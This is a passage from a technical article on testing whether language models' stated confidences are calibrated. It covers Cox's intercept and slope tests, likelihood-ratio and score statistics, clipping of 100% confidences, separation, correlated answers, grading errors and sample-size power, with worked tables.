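where p is the confidence and logit(p) is its log-odds. With a = 0 and b = 1, the true share of right answers equals p at every level of confidence. Changing a shifts all the log-odds by the same amount. Changing b stretches or squeezes them around zero, the log-odds of a 50% confidence. The table gives the true share of right answers at four levels of confidence for nine combinations of a and b.

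| a | b | At 30% | At 50% | At 80% | At 95% | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30% | 50% | 80% | 95% | None |
| −0.5 | 1 | 21% | 38% | 71% | 92% | Overconfident throughout |
| 0.5 | 1 | 41% | 62% | 87% | 97% | Underconfident throughout |
| 0 | 0.5 | 40% | 50% | 67% | 81% | Too extreme: overconfident above 50% |
| 0 | 1.5 | 22% | 50% | 89% | 99% | Too moderate: underconfident above 50% |
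| −0.5 | 0.5 | 28% | 38% | 55% | 73% | Overconfident above 27% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 52% | 62% | 77% | 88% | Overconfident above 73% |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 15% | 38% | 83% | 98% | Underconfident above 73% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 32% | 62% | 93% | 99% | Underconfident above 27% |

When b is 1, the sign of a gives the direction of the error for every answer. When b is not 1, the error changes direction where the calibration curve crosses the diagonal, at a confidence whose log-odds are a/(1−b). If a and b are both 0.5, the crossing is at log-odds of 1, or 73% confidence. You can then tell little about the direction of the error from the sign of a alone. A model with these values is underconfident when it reports 50% and overconfident when it reports 95%, so its average error depends on how often it reports each.

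The calibration intercept is therefore the estimate of a when b is fixed at 1. It is negative exactly when mean confidence exceeds accuracy. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of commercially available models, found that the models' confidence was higher than their accuracy when averaged over diverse tasks.

### The three tests

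The tests compare how well different values of a and b account for the marks. Write y = 1 for a right answer and y = 0 for a wrong one, and let q be the probability of a right answer according to the regression. The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the regression gives to the marks actually observed:

ℓ(a, b) = Σ [ y log q + (1 − y) log(1 − q) ]

The procedure has five steps:

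1. Convert each confidence p to its log-odds, L = log(p/(1−p)).
2. Compute ℓ(0, 1), for which q is simply the stated confidence.
3. Fit a with b held at 1. In statistical software, this means entering L as an offset, a term whose coefficient is fixed at 1. The estimate, a₁, is the calibration intercept.
4. Fit a and b together. The estimate b̂ is the calibration slope, and â is the intercept that goes with it.
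5. Compute the three likelihood-ratio statistics below.

Mean test: 2[ℓ(a₁, 1) − ℓ(0, 1)]

Slope test: 2[ℓ(â, b̂) − ℓ(a₁, 1)]

Joint test: 2[ℓ(â, b̂) − ℓ(0, 1)]

The term ℓ(a₁, 1) is added in the mean statistic and subtracted in the slope statistic, so the two statistics sum exactly to the joint statistic in any data set. This lets an evaluator see how much of the evidence against calibration concerns the overall level of confidence and how much concerns its spread.

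For a calibrated model, the mean and slope statistics each approximately follow a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, so each test rejects calibration at the 5% level when its statistic exceeds 3.84. The joint statistic has two degrees of freedom, so its cutoff is 5.99 and its p-value is exp(−x/2) for a statistic of x. These p-values may be inaccurate when there are few items.

Running the mean and slope tests separately, each at the 5% level, and rejecting calibration if either test fails would falsely reject nearly 10% of calibrated models, because the two statistics are close to independent. The joint test keeps the nominal false-alarm rate at 5%. An evaluator who cares only about the overall level of confidence can use the mean test instead, as long as they choose it before seeing the marks.

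The R package CalibrationCurves runs both fits and gives confidence intervals. In its worked example, a risk formula applied to 500 simulated test cases has an intercept of 0.22 (95% interval 0.003 to 0.44) and a slope of 0.82 (95% interval 0.67 to 0.98), so the predicted risks were slightly too low on average and somewhat too extreme. The output also includes a chi-square statistic of 8.43 with a p-value of 0.015, matching the joint test's formula, exp(−8.43/2) = 0.015.

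Some data sets do not allow all of these fits. If a model reports 90% for every answer, the log-odds do not vary, so the slope cannot be estimated, although the mean test still works. If the model gets every answer right, the intercept has no finite estimate.

### Score tests on the 100-item example

Cox's score test needs no fitting. It starts from the calibrated values a = 0 and b = 1 and measures how steeply the log-likelihood rises in each direction, relative to how steeply chance alone would make it rise. All the quantities come from the stated confidences and the residuals y − p:

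- U = Σ (y − p), the actual minus the expected number of right answers
- V = Σ p(1 − p), the variance of U for a calibrated model
- L̄ = Σ p(1 − p)L / V, the average log-odds, weighted by variance
- T = Σ (y − p)(L − L̄), which is negative when the model is more overconfident at high confidences than at low ones
- W = Σ p(1 − p)(L − L̄)², the variance of T for a calibrated model

The mean test compares z = U/√V with a standard normal distribution, and the slope test does the same with z = T/√W. The joint score statistic, U²/V + T²/W, also splits into a mean part and a slope part, because measuring L from its weighted average makes U and T uncorrelated when the model is calibrated.

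In the 100-item example, L̄ is 1.31, which corresponds to a confidence of about 79%. The rest of the calculation fits in a small table, with one row of totals for each confidence level.

| Confidence | Log-odds L | Residuals, summed | p(1−p), summed | Contribution to T | Contribution to W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 1 | 4.80 | −0.90 | 3.91 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | −2 | 4.80 | −0.16 | 0.03 |
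| 0.90 | 2.20 | −5 | 2.70 | −4.45 | 2.14 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 1 | 0.95 | 1.64 | 2.54 |
| Sum | | U = −5 | V = 13.25 | T = −3.87 | W = 8.62 |

The mean test gives z = −5/√13.25 = −1.37, with a p-value of about 0.17. The model got five fewer answers right than its confidences predicted, but a calibrated model would miss by at least that much fairly often. The slope test gives z = −3.87/√8.62 = −1.32, with a p-value of about 0.19. The joint statistic is 1.89 + 1.74 = 3.62, and its p-value is exp(−1.81), or about 0.16. None of the three tests rejects calibration.

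The 30 answers at 0.80 contribute almost nothing to W because their log-odds are close to the average, L̄. Information about the slope comes from answers with log-odds far from L̄, here mainly the 20 at 0.60 and the 20 at 0.95. A model with a narrow range of confidences therefore needs more items to estimate its slope equally precisely. A model that gave half its answers at 0.85 and half at 0.95 would need about 340 items to match the precision of the 100 here.

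The same sums give quick estimates of the intercept and slope. The slope is about 1 + T/W = 0.55 (standard error 1/√W = 0.34). The intercept with the slope held at 1 is about U/V = −0.38 (standard error 0.27). These are called one-step estimates because they come from the first step of the calculation that software repeats to fit a logistic regression, starting from a = 0 and b = 1. Repeating the calculation until the estimates stop changing gives a slope of 0.67 (standard error 0.29) and an intercept of −0.35 (standard error 0.25).

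| | Mean part | Slope part | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score statistic | 1.89 | 1.74 | 3.62 |
| p-value | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Likelihood-ratio statistic | 1.78 | 1.25 | 3.03 |
| p-value | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.22 |

The log-likelihoods behind the second pair of rows are −52.604 for the stated confidences, −51.714 with the intercept fitted and −51.090 with both parameters fitted. With enough data, the score and likelihood-ratio forms give nearly the same answer. With 100 items they still differ (3.62 and 3.03), so an evaluator should choose one form in advance and report which one it was.

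Failing to reject calibration here is weak evidence that the model is calibrated, because the confidence intervals are wide. The 95% interval for the slope runs from 0.10 to 1.24. It includes the ideal value of 1, but also 0.2, at which an answer given at 95% confidence would be only slightly more likely to be right than one given at 60%. The 95% interval for the intercept runs from −0.84 to 0.15.

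### Two intercepts with opposite signs

In the example, the intercept for the same 100 answers is negative when the slope is held at 1 (−0.38 from the one-step estimate, −0.35 from the full fit) and positive when the slope is free (+0.21 and +0.13). A reader who saw only "intercept +0.21" would conclude that the model was underconfident, although its mean confidence was 82% and its accuracy was 77%.

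The explanation lies in what each number measures. With the slope free, â is the fitted log-odds of a right answer at a confidence of 50%, where L is zero. No answer in the example had a confidence below 60%, so â extrapolates the curve to a place without data, and its standard error in the full fit is 0.50, about twice that of the calibration intercept. The one-step estimates are related by

â = a₁ + (1 − b̂) × L̄

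which here is −0.38 + 0.45 × 1.31 = 0.21. When most confidences are well above 50%, L̄ is positive, and a slope below 1 pushes â upward. A report should therefore state which intercept it gives. The one fitted with the slope held at 1 answers the question of whether the model is overconfident on average. The free one is useful only together with b̂, for drawing the curve or correcting new confidences.

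### Conflicting signs and names

Papers that fit the same regression may interpret its intercept differently. In Van Calster and colleagues' work and in CalibrationCurves, a negative intercept means that the predictions are too high. Lane (2025) gives the opposite interpretation in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, where a positive intercept indicates overconfidence on average and a negative one underconfidence. This conflicts with the regression, because with a slope of 1 and an intercept of +0.5, answers given at 80% confidence are right 87% of the time, which is underconfidence. Lane's interpretation of the slope agrees with the medical one.

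The same survey includes a measure closely related to Cox's test, the entropic calibration difference. It is the average of (p − y) × L over all items, which is the score for the slope with its sign flipped, divided by the number of items and without the correction for L̄. In the 100-item example it is 0.10. Lane takes a positive value to mean overconfidence, a negative value to mean underconfidence, and zero to mean perfect calibration. The signs can be read this way when all confidences are above 50%. Below 50%, L is negative and the sign flips, so a model that reports 20% and is right 60% of the time would wrongly count as overconfident. A value of zero doesn't prove calibration either, because a model that reports 50% for every answer always scores zero, even if it is right 90% of the time.

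Language researchers also use "calibration slope" for a different quantity. *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (Khallaf and Sharoff, 2026) compares measures of uncertainty for a classifier that sorts sentences into simple and complex. The paper's calibration slope is the coefficient from an ordinary linear regression of correctness on confidence rather than on its log-odds. The ideal value is still 1, and in the 100-item example the linear coefficient is 0.70, close to the logistic slope of 0.67. But the two can fall on opposite sides of 1. Suppose a model with intercept a = 0 and logistic slope b = 0.5 gives half its answers at 95% confidence and half at 99%. It is right 81.3% and 90.9% of the time, so it is badly overconfident at both levels. Yet the linear coefficient, which is the rise in accuracy divided by the rise in confidence, is 0.096/0.04, or 2.4.

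That paper is also inconsistent about what a slope below 1 means. Its summary of the measures describes such a slope as underconfident, while the appendix with the formulas describes it as overconfident. The paper's "calibration-in-the-large" is mean confidence minus accuracy, so a positive value means overconfidence, whereas in medicine a positive calibration intercept means underconfidence. The safest way to report any of these numbers is to write out the regression and state the direction of the error in words, such as "mean confidence exceeded accuracy by five points".

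### Confidences of exactly 0% and 100%

Language models asked for a percentage sometimes answer 100%. The log-odds of 100% are infinite, so the regression cannot use them. The mean test can still include these answers. A right answer at 100% has zero residual and zero variance, so it changes neither U nor V.

A calibrated model is never wrong at 100% confidence, so a single wrong answer there refutes calibration without any test, as does a right answer at 0%. Lane describes the same effect on log loss, a standard score equal to minus the average log-likelihood, which becomes infinite if one correct outcome was given a probability of zero. On one view Lane gives, a good prediction system should not assign zero probability to something that can happen; on the other, it is undesirable for one data point to decide the result, particularly when some labels in the answer key are wrong. An evaluator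 who finds a wrong answer at 100% should therefore first check that it was marked correctly.

If an answer given 100% confidence really is wrong, then 100% taken literally refutes calibration. But a model that reports whole percentages may be rounding, in which case 100% stands for anything from 99.5% upward. To keep such answers in the regression, evaluators clip the confidence values, replacing 100% with a value slightly below it and 0% with a value slightly above it. Published procedures often use limits set by convention, such as 0.001 and 0.999 in one estimation method that Lane reviews.

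The choice of clipping value can largely determine the result. Suppose the 20 answers at 0.95 confidence in the 100-item example had been at 1.0 instead. The table shows the score tests and the fully fitted slope for four clipping values, first with all 20 of those answers right and then with one wrong.

| 100% replaced by | Joint p-value, 20 of 20 right | Mean-test p-value, 19 of 20 right | Joint statistic, 19 of 20 right | Fitted slope, 19 of 20 right |
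|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.047 | 0.054 | 12.8 | 0.47 |
| 0.995 | 0.029 | 0.050 | 16.4 | 0.42 |
| 0.999 | 0.014 | 0.047 | 25.3 | 0.34 |
| 0.9999 | 0.009 | 0.046 | 37.9 | 0.26 |

When all 20 answers are right, the joint p-value levels off at about 0.008 as the clipping value approaches 1, because those answers drop out of the score test, leaving only the other 80. When one is wrong, the joint statistic does not level off. The wrong answer has a residual close to −1, and its log-odds grow from 4.6 at a clipping value of 0.99 to 9.2 at 0.9999, so this one item increasingly determines the slope. The mean test barely changes because it does not use log-odds.

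The chi-square p-value for the joint test also becomes unreliable. With a clipping value of 0.999 and one wrong answer, it is about three in a million. But a model calibrated at 0.999 gets at least one of 20 such answers wrong 2% of the time, so the p-value is far too small, even allowing for the evidence in the other 80 answers. When confidences are clipped, an evaluator should get the p-value from null simulation, using the clipped values as the stated confidences.

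A clipping value is easiest to defend if it follows from how the model reports confidence and the evaluator fixes it before seeing the marks. For whole percentages, 0.995 is the lowest value that rounds to 100%, so it is a lenient reading of a reported 100%. Repeating the analysis with 0.999 shows whether the conclusion depends on the choice. Whatever the clipping value, the report should state how many answers were given at 100% and how many of those were wrong, because a reader can interpret "one wrong out of 20 at 100%" without a regression.

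Token probabilities cause a milder version of this problem. They are rarely exactly 1, and software that stores their logarithms can compute finite log-odds for them. But a token probability of 0.999999 has log-odds of 13.8, so a wrong answer with that probability affects the slope even more than one whose confidence was clipped to 0.9999.

### Does the slope measure calibration?

Stevens and Poppe argue that the calibration slope alone does not measure calibration in any sense, and that its name has misled researchers. Their simplest example is a formula that predicts the difference between a patient's blood pressure in the clinic and at home. On one set of patients, its slope was 1.015, close to the ideal value of 1. They then added 30 mm Hg to every prediction. The altered formula overestimated the difference for every patient, by 4 to 60 mm Hg, but its slope was still 1.015.

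Adding a constant to the log-odds of every confidence changes the calibration intercept but not the fitted slope. In the 100-item example, adding 1 would turn 0.60 into 0.80 and 0.90 into 0.96. Mean confidence would rise from 82% to 92%, while accuracy stayed at 77%. The calibration intercept would fall from −0.35 to −1.35, but the slope would remain 0.67 because the free intercept fitted with it absorbs the shift.

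Stevens and Poppe also reanalysed a prediction rule for deep-vein thrombosis. Other researchers had evaluated the rule 12 times, each time developing it on 11 data sets and testing it on a twelfth. Across the 12 tests, the slope had almost no correlation with the ratio of expected to observed cases (0.016) or with the intercept (−0.059), but its correlation with the AUROC was 0.95. Stevens and Poppe conclude that the slope tracked how well the rule separated patients with thrombosis from those without, not its overall calibration. The slope and the AUROC are related, since confidences unrelated to correctness have a slope of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. But 12 tests of one rule can't show that the two measure the same thing. They are different measures, because halving the log-odds of every confidence doubles the slope but leaves the AUROC unchanged.

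The misuse Stevens and Poppe describe is common. Of 33 validation papers from 2016 and 2017 that used the term "calibration slope", 25 explicitly interpreted the slope as a measure of calibration, and 17 reported no other measure of calibration. Only nine also gave the intercept. Stevens and Poppe prefer the name "Cox slope" or "Cox's measure of spread", though they accept that the existing term is well established. The debate continued with *Reply to “Calibration slope versus discrimination slope”* (2020).

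People disagree less about how to use the slope than about what to call it. Standard methodological advice, which Stevens and Poppe endorse, is to read the slope together with the intercept or another measure of overall calibration. A slope that differs from 1 by more than chance allows is evidence of miscalibration whatever the intercept is, because the fitted curve then cannot coincide with the diagonal. But a slope of 1 doesn't show that a model is calibrated, since the model could still be overconfident by any amount that is constant in log-odds. The joint test avoids this problem because it checks both values, so a model with a slope of exactly 1 and a large enough negative intercept fails the mean part of the test.

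## Keeping false alarms at the stated rate

The mean, slope and joint tests take their cutoffs from normal and chi-square approximations, which are accurate only when there are many items. On a small test set, a nominal 5% test can reject a calibrated model far more or far less often than 5% of the time. One reason is that the number of right answers is always a whole number, while the normal and chi-square distributions are continuous. Another is that the number of errors has a skewed distribution when few are expected. A model with 1.5 expected errors can plausibly make four, which is 2.5 above the mean, but it can't fall more than 1.5 below the mean.

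### Thirty answers at 95% confidence

Suppose a model gives 30 answers, all at 95% confidence. If it is calibrated, it makes 1.5 errors on average, with a standard deviation of √(30 × 0.95 × 0.05) = 1.19. The mean test, z = U/√V, rejects when the number of errors is more than 1.96 standard deviations from 1.5, which here means four or more errors. By the binomial distribution, a calibrated model makes that many errors in 6.1% of test sets, more than the nominal 5%. With 10 such answers, two errors are enough to reject, and the false alarm rate is 8.6%. With 30 answers, the test cannot detect underconfidence, because even a perfect score is only 1.26 standard deviations from the expected 1.5 errors. A perfect score leads to rejection only with at least 73 answers.

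The result also depends on whether the software runs a score, likelihood-ratio or Wald test. The Wald test divides the fitted intercept, or the fitted slope minus 1, by a standard error calculated at the fitted value. For four errors in 30 answers, the p-value is 0.036 from the score test (the z above), 0.046 from the Wald test and 0.080 from the likelihood-ratio test. The exact p-value is 0.061.

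The table gives the size of each version when every answer has 95% confidence. The last row is for an evaluator who computes an ordinary 95% interval for accuracy and rejects calibration if the interval excludes 95%.

| Version of the mean test | 10 answers | 30 answers | 38 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 8.6% | 6.1% | 4.0% |
| Wald, on the intercept | 8.6% | 6.1% | 4.0% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.2% | 1.6% | 15.3% |
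| Exact binomial | 1.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| Normal interval for accuracy | 60.0% | 21.8% | 14.5% |

For answers given at 95% confidence, a likelihood-ratio test at the 5% level looks safe until there are 38 answers, when a perfect score first becomes enough to reject calibration. A calibrated model gets all 38 right 14% of the time, so adding items has made the test worse. In a Wald test on the log-odds, the standard error grows as the estimate moves away from calibration. If a model gives 20 answers at 50% confidence, 18 right answers give z = 2.95, 19 give only 2.87, and 20 give no finite estimate.

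The sizes in the last row are so high because the interval's width depends on the observed accuracy. After a perfect score, the width is zero, so the interval excludes every confidence below 100%. Bowyer and colleagues found zero-width intervals on real benchmarks, including one with 20 questions on tool use, as well as intervals that extended beyond 100%. They also simulated test sets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions for models with accuracies spread evenly from 0% to 100%. With 100 questions, the normal-theory 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, so a test based on them would have a size of 7.5%. Bootstrap intervals also contained the true accuracy too rarely.

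Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior instead. After 30 right answers out of 30, the Wilson interval runs from 89% to 100%. It contains the accuracies that the score test would not reject, so if all answers have the same confidence, the interval excludes that confidence exactly when the score version of the mean test rejects. Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a number of questions above which normal theory is safe, because it depends too much on context.

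The approximations improve when confidences vary. In the 100-item example, the mean test rejects only if the number of right answers differs from 82 by at least eight, which happens to a calibrated model about 3.8% of the time. The exact p-value for the observed 77 right answers is about 0.22, compared with 0.17 from the normal curve.

### Published error rates

Medical researchers have found that these tests raise false alarms at about the stated rate with as few as 100 patients. *Sample size considerations for external validation studies of prediction models* simulated patients from a data set on testicular cancer in which 45% had the outcome. When the predicted risks were correct, the intercept, slope and joint tests each rejected calibration in about 5% of samples of 100, 200 and 500 patients. Sadatsafavi, Saha-Chaudhuri and Petkau (2020), in *Model-based ROC (mROC) curve*, and Sadatsafavi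 and Petkau (2023), in *Non-parametric inference on calibration of predicted risks*, also found rates near 5% for the joint likelihood-ratio test with 100, 250 and 1,000 patients.

None of these studies reports the false-alarm rate of the intercept and slope tests on fewer than 100 items, or on confidences crowded near the top of the scale. Their predicted risks averaged about 50%, where each item is most informative. In Sadatsafavi and Petkau's simulations, 100 patients had a total variance Σ p(1 − p) of about 21, whereas 100 answers at 95% confidence have only 4.75. Sadatsafavi and Petkau suggest a total of at least 30 before relying on large-sample p-values, though they call the criterion behind this rule subjective. The rule is for their own tests, which use running totals of the residuals and rejected too rarely at 50 and 100 patients. By this rule, a test set with the mix of confidences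 in the 100-item example would need about 230 items, and one with every answer at 95% would need 632.

The testicular cancer study also found a false alarm specific to the mean test, which tests the intercept. When the stated risks were too extreme but right on average, this test rejected in 6.3% to 9.5% of samples. The study attributes this to the intercept estimate not being normally distributed. A likely cause is that the true probabilities were closer to 50% than the stated ones, so the number of events varied more than the test assumed. A wrong slope can therefore make the mean test reject even when the risks are right on average.

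Software can also apply a cutoff meant for models fitted to the same data they are tested on. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test usually sorts items into ten groups by confidence and adds up the squared gaps between actual and expected counts, each divided by its variance. *Benchmarking Goodness-of-Fit and Calibration Algorithms for Logistic Regression Classifiers* (Ebrahim and El-Kotory, 2026) compares the sum with a chi-square distribution with eight degrees of freedom, the convention for models fitted to the test data. A language model's confidences are not fitted to the test marks, so the right number is ten. Using eight would raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 11%.

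### When the slope has no finite estimate

Suppose a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence, all correct, and five at 60%, all wrong. A steeper curve always fits these results better, so the slope estimate increases without limit. Statisticians call this separation, because a confidence threshold separates the correct answers from the wrong ones. Software stops at an arbitrary large slope, sometimes without a warning. In *Separation-like irregularity and sample size optimism in high-discrimination logistic prediction models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated the development of medical risk formulas. When the predictors separated patients well, extreme fitted risks became common even though the software reported convergence.

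Separation is common on small test sets. It occurs whenever a model's only error is its least confident answer, which could easily happen to the agent that solved 49 of the 50 physics problems in *TheoPhysEval*. If the only error is instead the most confident answer, the slope goes to minus infinity. A model that uses only two confidence levels has no finite slope if all its answers at either level are right. With ten answers at the 95% level, this happens to a calibrated model at least 60% of the time.

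The three versions of the test give different results for the 15 answers above. The Wald test's standard error grows faster than the slope, so its p-value for the slope approaches 1, even though the marks are very unlikely under calibration. The joint likelihood-ratio statistic has a finite limit, with a p-value of 0.004. The joint score test gives a chi-square p-value of 0.013. The exact p-value is 0.019, which is the total probability of all outcomes with a score statistic at least as large as the observed one. The score test is therefore the most dependable of the three here, though its chi-square p-value is somewhat too small.

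An evaluator who wants to report a slope can use Firth's method, which always gives a finite estimate. It adds a penalty to the log-likelihood that discourages fitted probabilities close to 0 or 1:

ℓ*(a, b) = ℓ(a, b) + ½ log det I(a, b)

Here I(a, b) is the information matrix, which measures how precisely the data determine a and b. With only two levels of confidence, the penalty is equivalent to adding half a right answer and half a wrong one at each level. The fitted slope for the 15 answers is then 3.0, which is finite but very imprecise and depends on the penalty. Liang and colleagues caution that penalised estimates need to be evaluated separately, because their behaviour varies with the penalty and how it is tuned.

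### Simulated p-values for the slope and intercept

Null simulation, introduced above for ECE, also works for the intercept, slope and joint statistics. The p-value has the same form, where an exceedance is an artificial set whose statistic is at least as extreme as the real one:

p-value = (1 + exceedances) / (1 + simulations)

If 400 of 9,999 artificial data sets give a value at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (400 + 1)/(9,999 + 1), or 0.040. Adding 1 to both numbers counts the real data set as one more draw from the null distribution, which prevents a p-value of zero. Sadatsafavi, Saha-Chaudhuri and Petkau used simulated outcomes in this way to test whether the average predicted risk matched the observed rate.

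Score statistics are the easiest to simulate because they require no fitting and are always finite. If an evaluator simulates a fitted slope instead, dropping the artificial sets in which separation occurs would make the real slope look more unusual than it is, because those sets are the most extreme. Firth's method solves this problem by giving a finite slope to every set with at least two levels of confidence.

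Simulating outcomes from the stated confidences tests full calibration, even if the statistic is the slope. To test whether the slope is 1 while allowing the confidences to be too high or too low overall, an evaluator can shift every confidence by the calibration intercept and simulate from the shifted values. The intercept is then refitted on each simulated set. This test is approximate because it uses an estimated intercept.

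Exact and simulated tests often reject a calibrated model less than 5% of the time because the possible scores come in steps. With 30 answers at 95% confidence, rejecting at four or more errors gives a false alarm rate of 6.1%, and rejecting at five or more gives 1.6%. Keeping the rate below 5% therefore reduces the test's power. A correction for skew is a quicker alternative to simulation. *A Note on Calibration of Clinical Prediction Models with Copas Statistics* (Koziol, 2021) found that a simple one, the Cornish–Fisher approximation, gave adequate cutoffs for two related statistics in fairly small samples. For the 30 answers, it moves the mean test's cutoff from four errors to five, which matches the exact test.

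### Several answers to the same question

All of these p-values, including the simulated ones, assume that items are independent. Five answers to the same question are not, because a model that misunderstands the question is likely to get several of them wrong. Questions about the same source text can also share errors. If each question has m answers and the residuals of any two have correlation ρ, the variance of the total residual is larger than the test assumes by a factor of

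1 + (m − 1)ρ

With five answers per question and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3, so 300 answers carry as much information about the mean as 100 independent ones. The standard deviation is √3 times larger than assumed, so a nominal 5% mean test rejects whenever a correctly scaled z exceeds 1.96/√3 = 1.13 in absolute value, which happens 26% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

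| Answers per question | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6% | 11% | 16% |
| 5 | 10% | 26% | 36% |
| 10 | 16% | 40% | 52% |

Collecting more questions doesn't reduce these rates, because the factor depends only on the number of answers per question and their correlation. For example, ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran each model three times on 200 questions. If the correlation between runs were 0.9, the 600 answers from each model would be equivalent to about 214 independent ones.

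The remedy is to test at the level of the question. The evaluator averages the residuals within each question, divides the mean of these averages by its standard error, calculated from how much the averages vary between questions, and compares the result with a t distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of questions. The slope test works the same way, with each residual multiplied by L − L̄. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) also treats the question as the sampling unit and shows that tests on individual answers can reject calibrated confidences when answers to the same question share errors. The paper's own test, which looks for errors linked to features of the question, rejected between 4.85% and 5.9% of the time in seven simulations of calibrated models, and 6.3% of the time in an eighth that used graded rather than right-or-wrong marks.

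Testing the average residuals of questions or source texts becomes unreliable when there are few of them. Even if the averages were normally distributed, using a normal cutoff instead of one from the t distribution would raise the false alarm rate from 5% to about 8% with ten texts and 12% with five. High confidences make the averages far from normal. For example, a model might answer 20 questions five times each, always at 95% confidence, and get everything right. Every question then has the same average residual, 0.05, so the standard error is zero and the test rejects calibration with either cutoff. If the five answers to a question always agree, a calibrated model produces this result 36% of the time.

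Bowyer and colleagues found similar failures when they simulated groups of questions about shared texts. In small samples, intervals based on standard errors adjusted for the grouping still missed the true accuracy too often. Only a Bayesian model that let accuracy vary between texts had the right coverage at every sample size. That model estimates accuracy, so an evaluator would have to adapt it to test calibration.

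A simpler option on a small set is to pick one answer per question at random, without looking at the marks, and run an exact or simulated test on the selected answers. The test is valid whatever the correlation between answers to the same question, as long as the questions are independent. It discards some information. With five answers per question and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of items falls to 60% of what the full set would give. If several questions share a source text, the evaluator would have to pick one question per text, which may leave too few items for a useful test.

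### Errors in the marks

Wrong marks can make a calibrated model look overconfident. If a fraction ε of marks are reversed at random, a calibrated model's answers at confidence p receive a mark of right only p − ε(2p − 1) of the time. For 100 answers at 95% confidence, the score version of the mean test would then have these false-alarm rates:

| Share of marks reversed | Expected share marked right | Calibrated models rejected |
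|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0% | 3.4% |
| 1% | 94.1% | 7.3% |
| 2% | 93.2% | 14% |
| 5% | 90.5% | 48% |

Grading errors cause more false alarms as the number of items grows, because the test becomes better at detecting the shift they cause. The slope is even more sensitive to these errors, since it gives extra weight to answers far from the average confidence. In the 100-item example, all 20 answers at 0.95 were right. Marking one of them wrong by mistake would raise the joint score statistic from 3.62 to 6.23 and lower its p-value from 0.16 to 0.044, which is enough to reject calibration at the 5% level.

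*A grouped calibration test for logistic regression* (Ebrahim, 2026) measured this sensitivity in simulated medical data. A sign error reversed the prediction in 10 of the 1,000 records, which affects the test much as a reversed mark does. Ebrahim's test, which pools residuals in ten groups, kept its false-alarm rate below 10%, but Cox's joint test of intercept and slope did not. Pooling helps because it compares a large residual with the variance of the whole group, rather than with the variance of a single very confident answer, which is almost zero.

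An evaluator can also recheck the marks. Rechecking only the confident answers marked wrong would bias the result, because it would fix correct answers mistakenly marked wrong but miss wrong answers mistakenly marked right. Using another grader who sees neither the first mark nor the confidence avoids this bias.

When another language model grades the answers, the test has to account for its error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses an illustration in which the judge model recognises 90% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones. If a calibrated model gave answers at 95% confidence, this judge would mark 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 87% of them right on average, which looks like eight points of overconfidence. Null simulation can allow for this by marking simulated answers right with probability 0.87 instead of 0.95.

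The judge's error rates are estimated from a set of human-graded answers, which is often small. This creates uncertainty that remains however many answers the judge grades. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* includes this uncertainty in its interval for accuracy. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) includes it in a test of whether a model is reliable enough, which makes the test more cautious when there are few human grades. The test's false-alarm rate is the chosen level plus an error that shrinks as the human-graded and judge-graded sets grow. Both methods concern accuracy. To test calibration, an evaluator can repeat the null simulation over the plausible range of judge error rates, but this still assumes that the judge is equally reliable on confident and hesitant answers.

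### Choosing the test after seeing the marks

A test no longer keeps its stated false-alarm rate if the evaluator chooses it because of its result. Someone who sees that accuracy is below mean confidence and then runs a one-sided test for overconfidence at the 5% level is using a 10% test, because they would have tested for underconfidence if accuracy had been above mean confidence. Choosing between score and likelihood-ratio versions, clipping values or bins based on the results has a similar effect. Ebrahim and El-Kotory count more than fifty published tests of fit and calibration, so an evaluator has many to choose from.

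Testing many models or categories also produces false alarms. ffrench-Constant and colleagues used fifteen models and four question categories. Testing each of the 60 combinations separately at the 5% level would produce three false alarms on average if all the models were calibrated. Dividing the 5% level by the number of tests keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, but it makes each test much less powerful.

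An evaluator who wants to try several statistics on one test set can use null simulation to correct for picking the smallest p-value. They compute all the statistics on each artificial set, record the smallest p-value, and compare the smallest p-value from the real data with the distribution of those recorded values. They can also use one part of the data to choose what to test and run the test on the rest. Ebrahim and El-Kotory describe a test that searches one half of the data for the grouping that best exposes miscalibration, then tests that grouping on the other half. With 100 items, an even split would leave only 50 for the test.

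Collecting more items until the result is significant also raises the false-alarm rate. Running a 5% test after every 20 items, up to 100, would reject about 14% of calibrated models. An evaluator who expects to add items can use an e-value, a non-negative statistic whose average is at most 1 if the model is calibrated. Rejecting when the e-value reaches 20 therefore gives a false alarm at most 5% of the time. Ebrahim and El-Kotory describe a version of the Hosmer–Lemeshow test that produces an e-value and stays valid as more data arrive.

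## How many items are needed to detect miscalibration

Null simulation keeps false alarms at or below 5% on a test set of any size, but tests on a small set will still often miss real miscalibration. Evaluators can estimate how often before they mark any answers, because the power of the mean and slope tests depends mainly on the number of items, the confidences and the size of the miscalibration.

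### Power of the mean test

The mean test divides U, the actual minus the expected number of right answers, by its standard deviation under calibration. Each item with confidence p adds p(1 − p) to the variance. Let v be the average of p(1 − p), and suppose the model's true accuracy differs from its mean confidence by d. Then U averages nd, its standard deviation is √(nv), and z averages d√(n/v). From one test set to another, z varies around that average with a standard deviation of about 1. It passes the cutoff of 1.96 in 80% of test sets if its average is 0.84 higher, at 2.80. Setting d√(n/v) equal to 2.80 and solving for n gives the number of items for 80% power at the 5% level:

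n = 7.85 × v / d²

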